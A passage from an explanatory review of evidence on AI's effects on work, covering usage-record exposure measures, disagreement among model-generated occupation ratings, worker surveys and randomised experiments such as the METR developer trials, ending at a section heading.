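The automation share depends on how little the person contributes, not on how much the AI has to decide. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, but the original text largely determines the translation. Since January 2026, Anthropic has therefore also had Claude rate how much decision-making each user leaves to it, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

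The June 2026 edition compares this rating across products. Anthropic found the least autonomy in calculations, translations and short answers to questions, and the most in building websites, games and presentations, where many results are acceptable. Autonomy was on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more when making the same things. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. Claude Code sessions more often run on stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions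 that used its Sonnet models.

The same task, such as writing an article, may count as assistance or replacement depending on which program someone uses, so it is hard to give the task one fixed label.

Anthropic also found that people stay involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI augments these workers more than it displaces them. The finding is good evidence that people and Claude share the work, but it doesn't measure demand for the workers' labour.

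### Combining ratings and records

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, combine both kinds of evidence in a measure that they call observed exposure and intend as an indicator of displacement risk. For a single task it comes to this:

observed exposure = (at least 100 work-related records?) × (2023 rating of at least one half?) × automation weight

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is met and 0 otherwise. The first tests whether usage for the task reaches a threshold of about 0.0025% of the traffic. The second is a feasibility filter, which excludes every task that Eloundou and colleagues rated E0. The automation weight runs from 0.5, if people only use Claude collaboratively for the task, to 1, if the use is fully automated.

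A task that businesses have fully automated scores 1, and one that people only ever do together with Claude scores 0.5. Even a task with ten thousand records scores 0 if the 2023 ratings put it in E0. This is uncommon, since 97% of the usage that Anthropic had recorded was for tasks that those ratings treat as feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory score an occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each, which they had Claude estimate.

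The resulting scores are much lower than the ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could speed up 94% of the work according to the ratings, while observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. Part of the gap comes from tasks that AI could do but that Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone give to Claude. For example, authorising a prescription refill was rated fully exposed in 2023 but does not appear in the records. Pharmacies may have legal reasons for this, or they may use other software.

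Giving collaborative use half weight assumes that working with Claude threatens a job half as much as handing the task over, which is disputable. If collaboration raises demand for a worker, as an economic complement does, it should lower her score instead of raising it. If collaboration lets one person do the work of three, half may be too little. The records are not enough to settle this because they don't cover what happens after the conversation.

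In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) matched 200,000 conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot to O*NET's work activities, which are broader than its tasks. They labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If an accountant asks how to repair a spreadsheet formula, she is analysing data and the chatbot is teaching. AI assists with the first activity and performs the second, so the conversation counts as help for accountants and as possible competition for people who train them. Anthropic would classify the same conversation as learning, which it counts as augmentation. Unlike Anthropic's method, Microsoft's identifies who might lose work because of a helpful conversation, but it doesn't measure how much of her own task the user left to the AI.

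Both companies' records can miss professional work done with specialised tools. Mouchel and colleagues point out, for example, that lawyers who rely on specialised legal software will barely appear in the records of a general chatbot.

### Asking workers

Workers can report things that chat records don't contain, such as who used to do a task and what happened to the draft afterwards. The research institute Epoch AI asked about both in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), for which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults between 10 and 19 July 2026. Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits by sampling postal addresses, so the results should represent American employees better than a survey of online volunteers, and much better than one chatbot's records.

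The survey covered ten tasks that Epoch AI chose from O*NET to represent common knowledge work. For each task, workers reported whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, whether it had taken over work they used to give to someone else, whether it saved time, and how heavily they edited its output.

Of the people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, as did 46% of those who analyse data, 39% of those who read work documents and 25% of those who maintain records. The AI mostly did only part of the task. Software design was the task that workers most often handed over completely or almost completely, but only 10% did so. The share was below 7% for every other task.

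Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those in which it did most or all of it. This does not prove that delegating more saves more time, because people may delegate more when AI does the task well or when they are in a hurry. About one task in six took longer than before, perhaps because the worker struggled with the tool or used it to do the job more thoroughly.

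Workers kept 66% of the outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including 6% that they left untouched. They made more extensive revisions to 27%, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, workers may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they did not read it.

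The survey's most direct evidence of substitution is that one in five workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Analysing data was the most common such task, named by 7.1% of all respondents, followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). AI has replaced somebody in these tasks, but the 20% cannot be converted into hours or jobs, because a manager who once sent a contractor a single spreadsheet counts the same as one who has stopped using contractors altogether. The colleague may also have moved on to other work.

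A conversation can look like augmentation in a chat record even when the AI has replaced someone else's work. If a manager analyses sales figures with Claude over ten rounds, they are sharing the work, and Anthropic would classify the conversation as augmentation. But if she used to give those figures to a junior analyst, the AI has complemented the manager and substituted for the analyst, who doesn't appear in the record.

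Anthropic has begun to connect the two kinds of evidence by surveying Claude users and linking their answers to their recorded sessions. The linked sample, from spring 2026, has about 9,700 people. They are not typical workers, since about 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. They estimated that AI could do a larger share of their work alone than observed exposure would suggest, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic could not rule out that this was because enthusiasts delegate more.

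Ten percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within the next twelve months. Respondents worried more about other people's jobs, and most about those of junior colleagues. Over a third thought there was more than a 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within the year.

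## How far can these classifications be trusted?

Rankings of occupations by their exposure to AI differ widely. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared six rankings, including their own, and found a different occupation at the top of each: database warehouse specialists, telephone operators, genetic counsellors, wastewater treatment operators, mechanical drafters and telemarketers. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the researchers were measuring different things. The ranking headed by wastewater operators matches job descriptions against AI patents, and the one headed by telemarketers dates from before language models. But researchers still disagree widely even when they use the same definition of exposure and the same list of tasks.

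### Credit for software that nobody has built

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Exposure Scores* that Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings have become a central input to the debate about the future of work. Those ratings give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up enough only with added software. Mouchel and colleagues, who published new ratings of 18,796 occupation-task pairs in November 2026, kept the half credit to make the two sets comparable, then recalculated their results with credits ranging from zero to one.

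Suppose the workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on tasks that a general AI system can speed up directly, 50% on tasks that it could speed up only with added software, and 30% on tasks that it cannot speed up. The occupation's score is:

0.20 + 0.50 × credit

Suppose workers in one occupation spend 20% of their time on directly exposed tasks and another 50% on tasks that count towards the exposure score only if given credit. The occupation scores 0.20 with no credit, 0.45 with half credit and 0.70 with full credit. A government that counts occupations above 0.5 as exposed would include these workers only if it set the credit above 0.6, even though their work and the AI would be the same either way. The credit also changes how occupations rank. An occupation with 40% of its time directly exposed and the rest not exposed at all scores 0.40 whatever the credit, so it ranks above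 the first occupation only when the credit is below 0.4.

The same thing happens in the national figures. The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for added software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, seven models weighted equally | 2026 ratings, models weighted to fit Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
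| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

When tasks in the disputed class get no credit, more workers are exposed on the 2026 ratings than on the 2023 ratings, and when those tasks get full credit, far fewer are. The credit also affects how occupations rank. The 2023 ranking and the 2026 ranking fitted to Claude use have a correlation of 0.92 at half credit, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts. The 2026 ratings are less sensitive to this choice because the new raters put fewer tasks in the disputed class. Going from no credit to full credit multiplies the 2023 count of exposed workers by more than thirteen and the equally weighted 2026 count by three and a half.

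Mouchel and colleagues consider the credit a judgement about the purpose of an index, which data can't settle. That seems right for an index of what AI can do today. But an official planning retraining for the next five years needs to know which software firms will build, and evidence can help with that. The new ratings provide some rough evidence. Of the 7,641 pairs classed as needing added software in 2023, the version fitted to Claude use now puts 18% in the directly exposed class and 41% in the unexposed class. The raters and the instructions changed as well as the technology, so these shares don't show how much of the imagined software has been built. Until someone measures that, the best approach is to publish the counts under several credits, as Mouchel and colleagues do.

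### Changing the rater

Most recent ratings come from language models, and a different model can give different answers. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the 2023 definitions to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. When Yin, Vu and Persico ran the same labour market analysis with each set of scores, the size of the estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

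*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports much better agreement. With a different rating scheme and newer models, the occupation scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash had a correlation of about 0.97 with those from both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The two results are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. If one model gave every occupation half the score that another gave, the correlation would be perfect, but the two models could give very different counts of occupations above 0.5.

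Mouchel and colleagues also found that the order of the ratings was more reliable than their level when they changed the instructions instead of the model. Their seven models rated every task twice, once with the full instructions, including the news passages and workplace data, and once with only a short prompt. The short prompt put 69.0 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 39.0 million for the full instructions. Yet the two versions were about equally good at ranking tasks that people give to Claude above tasks that they don't. Claims about order, such as that office work is more exposed than construction, are therefore much safer than claims about how many workers are exposed.

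Agreement between raters also doesn't prove that they are right. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the 2023 ratings and another popular index based on the abilities each job requires largely relabel how much mental work an occupation involves. If so, raters may agree because they can all recognise desk work, and a fall in employment among "exposed" occupations could come from anything that affects desk jobs, such as remote work. Steele and Cruz cite a study that found a correlation of 0.7 between the jobs that people can do remotely and the jobs that generative AI can do. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, adds that these two indices both draw on O*NET, so they are not wholly independent.

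The obvious check is to ask people who do the work. Mouchel and colleagues had human annotators and stronger models judge some of the disputed labels, but they don't count the results as evidence because they had picked tasks on which their own labels looked good. They propose that people with experience of the occupations label disputed tasks drawn at random, but nobody has yet done this for the new ratings.

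### Testing a rating against itself

The observed exposure measure of Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic draws on records of what people do with AI, but it leaves out every task that was rated unfeasible in 2023. It therefore depends partly on the 2023 ratings and can't serve as a fully independent test of them.

Mouchel and colleagues measured how much the filter inflates the ratings' apparent accuracy. They took pairs of tasks, one with observed exposure and one with none, and checked how often the 2023 ratings scored the first higher, counting ties as half. Across all 3,391 tasks in the test, the ratings were right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the 1,863 tasks that had passed the filter, they were right only 54% of the time, and the new ratings were right 64% of the time. Most of the 2023 ratings' apparent success came from separating feasible tasks from unfeasible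 ones, and the filter guarantees that they never miss a used task when doing so.

This problem probably has little effect on the ranking of occupations. The filter removes very little Claude usage, and a measure that Steele and Cruz built from Claude and ChatGPT records without the filter has a correlation of 0.89 with observed exposure. Some of that agreement is automatic because half of their measure comes from Claude, but a correlation that high would be unlikely if the filter largely determined the results.

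The ratings that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use are also partly circular. About 92% of the tasks in the fit have an observed exposure of zero, which may mean that AI cannot do them or only that nobody has tried with Claude. To separate these cases, the researchers gave a zero less weight when the seven models rated the task as exposed, so the correction depends partly on the ratings it is meant to correct. With so many zeros, the fit also favoured the most cautious rater, giving just over half the weight to one model, Qwen3. The researchers recommend the equally weighted version for describing what AI can do rather than how people use it.

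### Whose conversations are these?

Usage records cover people who chose a particular product, not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations make up 32% of conversations on Anthropic's chat website and 52% of its business traffic, although these occupations employ only 3.4% of American workers. Food preparation employs 8.8% of workers but accounts for 0.7% of conversations.

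Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of usage records matters by repeating the same analysis of American employment from 2015 to 2024, changing only the records used to calculate exposure. With the earliest data from Claude's chat website, from December 2024, employment fell by 0.12 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra exposure. With data from February 2026, it fell by 0.22 points. When they replaced the chat records with records of business use, the estimate became positive, though not distinguishable from zero. Both sets of records relied on the same company's models and classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to who the users are. Businesses also give Claude different work, so part of the difference may reflect how they use AI.

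They divide each occupation's score by how much the platform over-represents it. If an occupation has 1% of workers and 4% of conversations, its score falls to a quarter of its original value. This correction shrinks the estimated effect on employment by 93% for the Claude-based measure and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. The top-ranked occupations change from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

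The correction has a serious weakness. As Yin and Ogut acknowledge, it reduces a measure based only on each occupation's share of conversations to the occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI. Their main measure also includes ratings, but very large occupations still rise to the top, so cashiers may rank high partly because there are so many of them. Yin and Ogut treat the raw and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range, which is more defensible than choosing either. In their hypothetical example of a $10 billion retraining fund, the raw ranking sends 39% of the money to occupations that the corrected ranking does not identify as exposed.

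### A conversation is not a task

Even a representative sample of conversations would be hard to turn into a record of work, because many of them have other purposes. Appel and colleagues report that in November 2025, 46% of conversations on Anthropic's chat website were for work, 19% were for coursework and 35% were personal, as classified by Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory count only work-related conversations. Steele and Cruz could not do this with their Claude data, which may partly explain why jobs that involve helping people, including teaching, were the most exposed category in their measure.

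The classifier then has to match each conversation to the nearest task on a list written to describe occupations, not chats. Yin and Ogut cite a study by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher that compared such matches with a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task "edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers have occupations that include it. The correlation between the chat-based and survey-based shares of use was below 0.4.

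A match also doesn't mean that AI did the whole task. Mouchel and colleagues found records of Claude use for 304 tasks that their fitted ratings class as unexposed, including preparing and delivering chemistry lectures. Claude can help to write a lecture, but the lecturer still has to give it. A usage measure counts the whole entry as AI use, while the ratings class it as unexposed because AI doesn't halve the time it takes. Both are misleading if the lecturer's preparation has become much quicker.

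Anthropic's records don't contain the user's occupation. If an accountant asks for a short program to clean a spreadsheet, the conversation will probably count towards a programmer's task. Programmers' high scores therefore combine use by programmers, who may be complementing their own work, with use by other people, who are substituting AI for a programmer.

Models assign all of these labels, with little human checking, and Claude itself judges whether it completed a task successfully. For the measures it added in January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback. It tested the labels for business traffic on internal and artificial examples. Appel and colleagues are confident that the measures point in the right direction but warn that none is exact.

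### Tasks that fall on both sides

If AI clearly replaced people in some tasks and assisted them in others, usage records should show it. Steele and Cruz looked at 1.9 million Claude queries from August 2025 and found that most tasks had similar numbers of automated and augmented queries. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because about 85% of the 17,659 tasks had no queries at all, so both numbers were zero. Steele and Cruz also compared counts rather than shares, so a task with a dozen augmented queries and no automated ones would look balanced. Still, only 223 tasks leaned strongly towards augmentation, and most of these involved teaching, counselling or scholarly writing.

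*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to label 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries according to whether automation of any kind, including robots and ordinary software, would substitute for workers, augment them or do both. The "both" label, which meant that neither effect clearly predominated, covered roughly 45% to 55% of the exposed tasks. The labels depended on the country as well as the task. In low-income countries, 43% of the task labels changed from exposed to unexposed when the model labelled tasks for local conditions instead of American ones. These labels have all the weaknesses of model judgements described above, but the paper found that country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed ones in most of the countries tested.

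Task lists also capture little of the judgement and coordination in a job. One O*NET entry for lawyers, which covers writing briefs and opinions and filing appeals with state and federal courts, gets the maximum score in Mouchel and colleagues' fitted ratings. Preparing a brief includes deciding which argument to lead with and which to drop, but the entry doesn't list those decisions separately. Their rule that the slowest step determines the label makes this worse. If drafting takes nine hours and choosing the argument takes one, the brief counts as directly exposed. That is fair as an estimate of time saved, but the client may be paying mainly for the hour spent choosing the argument. Coordination is even easier to miss because it often happens between tasks, as when two colleagues agree on who will call the client.

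### The colleague who is not in the transcript

The style of a conversation can be a poor guide to its economic effect, as an invented example shows. A marketing manager pastes her draft of a product brochure into a chat with Claude and asks what is unclear. Claude replies that page two mentions a warranty that page one contradicts. She corrects it, asks why one sentence reads badly and rewrites it herself. Then she asks for three headlines, rejects two and reworks the third. The brochure is finished after fourteen rounds.

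She asks Claude for criticism, explanation and joint revision, all of which Anthropic's classifier would count as augmentation. That is correct in two of the looser senses of "complement", because she and Claude shared the work and she probably wrote a better brochure than she would have alone. But until that month a colleague, whom the transcript doesn't mention, had spent four hours editing each of her drafts. The firm now needs four fewer hours of his labour per brochure.

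In the afternoon she asks Claude in a single line to translate the brochure into Portuguese and uses the result unchanged. The classifier would call this automation. But the firm had never paid for a Portuguese version, so no translator loses work, and if orders arrive from Brazil the firm may need to hire somebody to handle them. In calculating observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory would give the morning's kind of use half weight and the afternoon's full weight, although only the morning's replaced anyone. Agrawal and his co-authors make the same point in a remark quoted by Steele and Cruz, that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation."

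A better classifier would not solve this, because only the manager can say who used to edit her brochures.

### What each measure can still support

The capability ratings are useful for ranking broad kinds of work by how much time AI could save, but they don't measure demand for workers. All three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rank computing occupations first, office support second and construction last. A count of exposed workers means little unless we also know who or what did the rating, how much credit was given for software that hasn't been built yet, and what threshold was used to count a worker as exposed.

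Usage records are good evidence of what one company's customers do with its product, and of how that changes over time if the classifier stays the same. The split between automation and augmentation is evidence of how much people share the work with Claude. Yin and Ogut conclude that such records capture augmentation among users better than substitution in the workforce, partly because workers who have lost tasks to AI may not appear in them.

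Some evidence suggests that observed exposure predicts displacement. Official US projections of an occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. This support is modest because the projections are themselves forecasts, and Yin and Ogut found that correcting for Claude's user base removes 45% of the association. The research organisation Equitable Growth cautions that nobody can yet know whether exposure estimates are correct, because there is too little evidence to compare them with.

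Much of the research on employment also relies on exposure scores, including a prominent study of payroll records that uses both the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's usage data. The findings of such studies deserve more trust if they hold with different raters and with usage data from another platform. Surveys such as Epoch AI's can find cases in which AI has taken over a colleague's task, but they rely on the memory of workers who kept their jobs.

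## What happens when workers are given AI for particular tasks?

Experiments do not have to rely on workers' memories. Researchers give AI to randomly chosen workers and compare their work with that of the others, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Most of these experiments test whether AI improves people's work, not whether it is a "complement" in the economist's sense, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon, or even six months, can't show whom the employer will hire next.

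### Who gains most

In Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment, ChatGPT seems to have replaced the writers' effort more than it added to their skill, since the text they produced with it was no better than its raw output. Less skilled writers saved the most time, as Quispe and Xu note in their review of such studies. The tasks suited ChatGPT because they were short and needed no knowledge of a particular firm or client. Participants used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which predated GPT-4.

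Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in their ordinary jobs while the employer introduced, in stages, a tool that read each customer chat and suggested replies. The tool used a language model of the GPT-3 generation, which predates ChatGPT. Productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to Quispe and Xu, while the most skilled agents gained almost nothing.

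Agents kept some of their gain in speed during outages, when the tool stopped making suggestions, especially if they had used it for longer. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, a benefit that Noy and Zhang could not have observed in a single session. However, the employer decided who got the tool and when, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random assignment.

Both studies support the claim that AI improves the work of less skilled people. Their findings are less encouraging for experienced workers, whose skill becomes less scarce.

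AI doesn't always narrow the gap between workers. Otis and colleagues gave AI advice to small-business owners in Kenya and found no overall effect, because the stronger owners did better with it and the weaker ones did worse. A novice support agent gets a suggested reply to a particular customer, but a business owner has to decide which general advice fits her shop. That decision takes some of the skill the weaker owners lacked, which may explain the difference between the two settings.

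### The uneven frontier of AI ability

Most office jobs mix tasks that AI does well with tasks that it does badly, and a worker may not know which is which. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) calls the boundary between them "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The paper's experiment, first described in a 2023 working paper, involved the April 2023 version of GPT-4 and 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy that accepts about 1% of its applicants.

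About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did these tasks well. The other consultants worked on a business case, advising a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions and documents.

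Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short set of videos and documents on how to use it. Doing well could increase their bonuses.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New shoe** | | | |
| Average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
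| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for clear, persuasive reasoning | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, AI made the consultants faster and their work better, according to graders who did not know who had used it. The advantage shrank to between 12% and 14% when design students graded only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. The experiment is good evidence that AI improved the consultants' work, but it does not show complementary performance because it had no group in which GPT-4 did the whole project alone.

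On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The paper's abstract gives this as "19%", but as a share of the unaided consultants' success rate the drop is nearer 23%. The consultants who used GPT-4 probably still did better than GPT-4 alone, which tended to get the case wrong without guidance. The drop was larger among those who had received training, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

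A manager could not have spotted the mistakes from the quality of the writing. Graders who did not know the correct answer to the brand case scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. The researchers estimate that wrong recommendations consultants wrote with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without AI scored about 6.

The researchers tested only one task beyond the frontier and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it, so the 19-point difference does not measure how often AI misleads consultants. It does show that AI can mislead able people doing familiar work with their bonuses at stake. A current model would probably solve this case, which only requires combining information from a spreadsheet and some interview notes. But each new model moves the frontier, so a consultant who learned GPT-4's limits in 2023 has to learn the limits of newer models.

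This experiment also seems to show that weaker workers gained most. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task, without GPT-4, improved by 31% when they used it on the shoe project, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. But some people in the lower half had simply had a bad first task and would have improved anyway, so part of this gap would have appeared even if GPT-4 had helped everyone equally.

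### What happens to the hours saved

An experiment on a set task can measure the time saved but not what people do with that time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms for six months, with access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for e-mail, meetings and documents, assigned at random. Software logs recorded how long people spent in each program, so the results do not rely on workers' own estimates of their speed.

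Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on e-mail. Of the workers given access to Copilot, the 80% who used it spent two hours less a week on e-mail in the second half of the experiment. Across the whole study, the average saving for everyone with access, including those who did not use Copilot, was 1.3 hours a week. The estimate for regular users is 3.6 hours, but it attributes the entire saving to them, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

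Copilot users replied to about as many conversations as before, and about as quickly, but did less e-mail outside normal hours. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without e-mail. Yet the researchers found no sign that people took on different work. Time in meetings did not change, nor did the number of documents for which the worker was the main editor. When the worker used Copilot regularly, documents that several people wrote together were finished about three days sooner, out of an average of twelve.

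Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is demand: people have only so much e-mail to answer, so they finish sooner, but they may hold just as many meetings if meetings become more useful. The second is coordination: workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement. Dillon and colleagues favour coordination, because workers changed the habits they could change alone and kept the others. But they could not test this properly. Even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users among their colleagues, on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a few people in a firm get AI, and the results might be quite different in a firm that gave it to everybody and reorganised the work.

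The result supports a modest form of improvement, since people did the same work in less time. It also illustrates why time saved on one task may never appear in a firm's accounts. If a worker spends two hours less on e-mail and stops working in the evening, she benefits, but the firm sells nothing more. The gains in writing were also far smaller than in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Regular users finished documents about 5% sooner, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the reason is that the logs measured the time from a document's start to its completion, including days when nobody touched it.

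### Developers who believed they were faster

By early 2025, several experiments had found that AI sped up programmers. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, finished 56% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that such a task is unlike most programming and probably resembles code the model had learned from. Other studies used real work but measured output by lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code, or developers may split their work into smaller pieces.

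Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. To avoid both problems, they recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, which gave 246 jobs averaging two hours each. After the developer had defined a job, a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for it. When it was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

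Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and this slowed them down. They were free not to use it, so someone who knew exactly when it would help would have used it only then and lost no time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so a few may have accepted slower work because it was easier. That would explain why they used AI but not why they thought it had saved time.

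Screen recordings help to explain the delay. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and the developers' expertise. The developers lost more time on jobs they knew well, and several said that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. Newcomers to a project have no such knowledge, so the result may not apply to them, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The study also had only 16 developers, who recorded their own working time.

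AI did not complement these developers' work even in the sense of improving it. The finding that remains most relevant is probably that they misjudged how much time AI saved them, because so much other evidence about AI at work comes from asking people for that estimate.

People can also underrate AI that helps them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 knowledge workers each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half of them used an interface that made them state their goals and divide up the task before the AI wrote a draft. They wrote better briefs than the others, and did so again on the second brief, when the extra steps had been removed. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring to use, so an employer who chose between the two interfaces by asking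 staff would probably have picked the one that led to worse briefs.

### People who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole jobs with little supervision. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 jobs. For the returning developers, AI now cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no change. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and called them unreliable because of who had taken part and which jobs they had submitted.

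Workers can bias a trial by choosing which jobs to submit, even if a fair coin toss decides whether they can use AI on each one. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. If she submits all ten, the expected average is 10 hours per job without AI and 6.8 hours with it, a saving of 32%. If she withholds the four jobs that AI speeds up, because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will find that AI saves no time.

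Between 30% and 50% of METR's developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to join the trial, though METR offered $50 an hour for work of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate also put people off. If the people who refused are those AI helps most, the estimate of AI's benefit is too low for developers as a whole, even if it is accurate for those who took part.

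Dropping out after random assignment is a worse problem because it can bias the comparison even for the people who took part. In the second trial, one developer finished none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. If developers tend to abandon the jobs that take longest by hand, the two groups of jobs are no longer alike, and work without AI looks faster than it is.

METR concludes that the real speedup was probably larger than its estimates. That is plausible but not certain, because it assumes that AI really helps the developers and tasks missing from the data. Developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all, so their refusal to work without it is better evidence that they expect a speedup than that they get one.

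The same selection had already affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recounts holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore somewhat overstate the effect, even for early 2025. The developer found it much harder to believe that the newer models available by the time the results came out would slow anyone down.

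Agents also make the time spent on a job hard to define. A developer who does something else while an agent runs may record an hour for a job that took ten minutes of attention. METR has considered paying people more for shorter, more intensive trials, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, but then even more people might refuse to join.

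### Faster at what?

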